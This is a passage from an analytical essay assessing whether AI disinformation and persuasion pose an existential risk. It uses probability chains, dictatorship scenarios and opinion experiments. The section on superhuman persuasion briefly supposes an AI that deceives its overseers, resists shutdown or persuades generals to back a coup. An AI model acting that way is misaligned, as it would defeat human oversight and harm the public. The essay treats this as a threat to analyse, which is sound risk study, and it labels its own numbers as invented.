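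This argument is harder to dismiss than the idea that disinformation will end civilization, because it requires only that disinformation contribute to the harm. Its weak point is the size of that contribution, since the measured effects of disinformation outside the laboratory are mostly small or unknown, and other influences can be much larger. Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand (2024) estimated that Facebook posts that raised doubts about COVID-19 vaccines, but that fact-checkers had not flagged as false, reduced Americans' willingness to get vaccinated 46 times as much as flagged misinformation did. Some of the most widely seen posts were accurate stories from mainstream newspapers about rare deaths after vaccination.

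A small effect can matter near a threshold. Suppose that each person with a disease would infect four others in a population with no immunity. If 76% of people are immune, each case infects 4 × 0.24 = 0.96 others on average, and the outbreak shrinks. If 74% are immune, each case infects 1.04 others, and it grows. A drop of two percentage points can decide whether an outbreak grows only if immunity was already close to 75%, just as a few thousand votes can decide only a close election. Even then, a growing outbreak is very far from an existential catastrophe.

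Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen published their paper in August 2022, before ChatGPT's release, and focused mainly on the programs that choose what people see on social media. Those programs control attention, which is scarcer than false content. The paper's argument therefore applies less directly to language models, which mostly make content cheaper to produce. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen also chose not to weigh AI's benefits against its harms. Chatbots can weaken belief in conspiracy theories, so the net effect of language models on a society's response to a pandemic could even be positive.

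### When almost anything is a risk factor

The concept itself may be too broad to be useful. In symbols, a condition F is a risk factor for an existential catastrophe X if

P(X given F) > P(X without F)

which sets no minimum for the difference. Unemployment, bad harvests and tired diplomats would all probably qualify. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen's own list includes the carbon emissions from training AI models.

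The best reply is to ask how large the difference is. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord proposed measuring a risk factor by how much total existential risk would fall if the factor were as low as possible. He put the total risk over the next century at about one in six, and guessed that at least a tenth of it would disappear if great powers were certain not to fight one another. By his estimate, the possibility of such a war contributes more than one percentage point. These figures are guesses, but they let us compare risk factors. Nobody has made a similarly careful estimate for disinformation written by language models.

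Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen point out that an existential risk can deserve attention even if it is improbable, because so much is at stake. Suppose that the chance of a pandemic killing everyone this century is 1 in 1,000, and that disinformation raises it by one hundredth of its value. The increase is 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00001, or 1 in 100,000. With 8 billion people alive, that is an expected 80,000 deaths, not counting future generations. This is a good reason not to ignore small contributions to existential risk. But the same calculation makes almost every social problem look important, so it can't show that reducing disinformation deserves more effort than, say, improving disease surveillance.

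### Dictatorship without end

The end of democracy would lead most directly to existential catastrophe through a permanent dictatorship. The argument is that disinformation helps an autocrat take power, AI helps the regime find and suppress every opponent, the regime or others like it spread across the world, and no one can ever remove them. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen say that a stable regime of the kind Orwell imagined would count as an existential catastrophe under Ord's definition.

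In their account, however, surveillance is what makes such a regime possible. Disinformation might help it come to power, but so might a military coup, an economic crisis or an honest election whose winner never holds another. Once an autocrat controls the police and the press, covert propaganda from fake accounts matters much less.

Dictatorships have also ended in many ways. Leaders die, successors change course, armies refuse to shoot, and countries lose wars. In *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan argued that new technology could remove some of these weaknesses, and that a world government would remove another by leaving no freer countries for people to compare with their own. He guessed there was a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government would arise in the next thousand years and last at least a thousand more.

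Past dictatorships are limited evidence about a regime with AI. An autocrat who can replace informers and soldiers with machines needs the loyalty of fewer people, so fewer people can refuse an order. This makes very long dictatorships a more serious concern than history alone would suggest. Disinformation becomes a smaller part of that concern, because the regime would stay in power mainly by using machines for surveillance and force.

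### Multiplying the steps

An argument with several uncertain steps can sound stronger than it is. The chance that all of them happen is the product of the chances of each, given that the earlier ones have happened. Here is an example with invented numbers:

- Disinformation from language models seriously damages a major democracy: 0.2
- Given that damage, the country stops being a democracy: 0.1
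- Given that, most of the world collapses or falls under dictatorship: 0.05
- Given that, humanity never recovers: 0.1

The result is 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000. Even if the other three steps were certain, the total would be only 1 in 20, the probability of the least likely step. The table shows how changing one number affects the result.

| Case | Serious damage | Democracy ends | Spreads worldwide | Permanent | Result |
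|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting numbers | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Damage is certain | 1 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 1 in 2,000 |
| Worldwide spread is likelier | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Worldwide spread is very unlikely | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.0005 | 0.1 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

Nearly all the research on AI and disinformation concerns the first step. Even proof that language models will seriously damage a major democracy would raise the result only fivefold. Little evidence would help anyone choose between 0.5 and 0.0005 for the third step, and that choice changes the result a thousandfold.

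It would be a mistake to estimate each step in isolation and then multiply, because the steps may have causes in common. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the world is fragile, in which case each of the four steps has a probability of 0.5, and a 90% chance that it is sturdy, in which case each has a probability of 0.05. Someone who looked at any one step alone would give it a probability of

0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.095

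Multiplying four of these as if they were independent gives 0.095⁴, or about 1 in 12,000. The correct calculation treats the two kinds of world separately:

0.1 × 0.5⁴ + 0.9 × 0.05⁴ ≈ 0.0063

That is about 1 in 160, or 77 times as high. Kasirzadeh in effect argues that the world may be fragile in this way, so that whatever makes one failure likely also makes the next one likely. If so, people who multiply small probabilities as if they were independent will badly underestimate the danger.

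Dependence can also reduce the risk. If one large democracy collapsed, others might become alarmed and strengthen their courts, election offices and news media, making the failure less likely to spread than it had seemed beforehand. The chain also leaves out some routes, such as disinformation worsening a pandemic without ending any democracy, and a full estimate would have to add their probability. The invented numbers are useful for identifying which disagreements matter most, but not for estimating the size of the risk.

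### Superhuman persuasion

A separate argument concerns AI that is far better at persuasion than any person. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, predicted in 2023 that AI would reach this point well before it surpassed humans in general intelligence. If a system could talk almost anyone into almost anything, its owner might win every election or persuade generals to support a coup, and so might an AI with aims of its own.

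This argument has little in common with the one Marcus made in 2022, since it doesn't depend on models being unreliable or propaganda being cheap. Axios lists among the dangers an autonomous system that deceives its overseers and resists being shut down. Such a system might have to persuade only a handful of people. Limits on the public's attention would offer little protection, because watching the system is the overseers' job.

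Whether the evidence supports this depends on what "superhuman" means. If it means more persuasive than skilled humans in a written debate, models already are. But those debates move opinions by some points on a scale, which is very different from persuading a general to betray the government. The modest gains that Hackenburg and colleagues found from larger models suggest steady improvement rather than a sudden leap, but a trend among models from early 2025 and before does not reliably show how persuasive later models could become.

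Better evidence would come from experiments in which people have strong reasons to resist, such as guards protecting a password that an AI tries to talk them into revealing. Researchers would need to test whether success rises steeply as models improve, whether people make serious sacrifices they later regret, and whether a second AI that advises the target cancels the effect. They can't learn this from studies of fake news sites and hallucinated citations.

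### Whether talk of extinction distracts people

Some critics think the debate about extinction does harm by drawing attention away from problems such as disinformation. In 2023 the editors of Nature urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that the UK House of Lords took a similar view and counted disinformation among the more immediate risks. In *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to Nature, a former academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk asks why people shouldn't care about both present and future risks, since good regulation has to deal with both.

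In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested how such narratives affect public opinion. They ran three experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and the United Kingdom. Different groups read five headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity, its immediate harms or its benefits, while a control group read none. Everyone then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these outcomes were or how much they would matter, though not every experiment asked all three questions.

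The headlines about extinction made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, and in the first experiment that concern rose by 0.18 points. In every group of the third experiment, people thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that the immediate harms were more likely.

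In the second experiment, however, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance after a correction for the large number of tests. The larger third experiment found an increase of 0.11 points, too small to distinguish from chance. The drop in the second experiment was therefore probably a fluke, or at most a weak effect.

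These experiments are good evidence that a few headlines about extinction don't make people stop worrying about misinformation or job losses. They are weaker evidence about the effects of months of news coverage, and they don't measure how politicians spend their time or how foundations spend their money. Time and money are limited, so spending more on one problem can leave less for another, even if people worry about both.

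Marcus objects to talk of doom for a different reason. In September 2026 he argued that it had made the leading AI companies richer and more powerful, because investors respond to warnings about an all-powerful technology by putting in billions more. He considers the resulting concentration of power dangerous in itself. Testing his claim about investment would require evidence about investors rather than newspaper readers.

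Campaigners who call disinformation an existential threat may also gain less support than they expect. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) conclude that messages about extinction have not led to sustained public action on AI. They tested messages on 1,063 people and found that concern rose when a message dealt with more immediate harms, such as job loss, damaged relationships or poor mental health. Fake calls about an election may likewise concern the voters who receive them without any claim that humanity is at stake.
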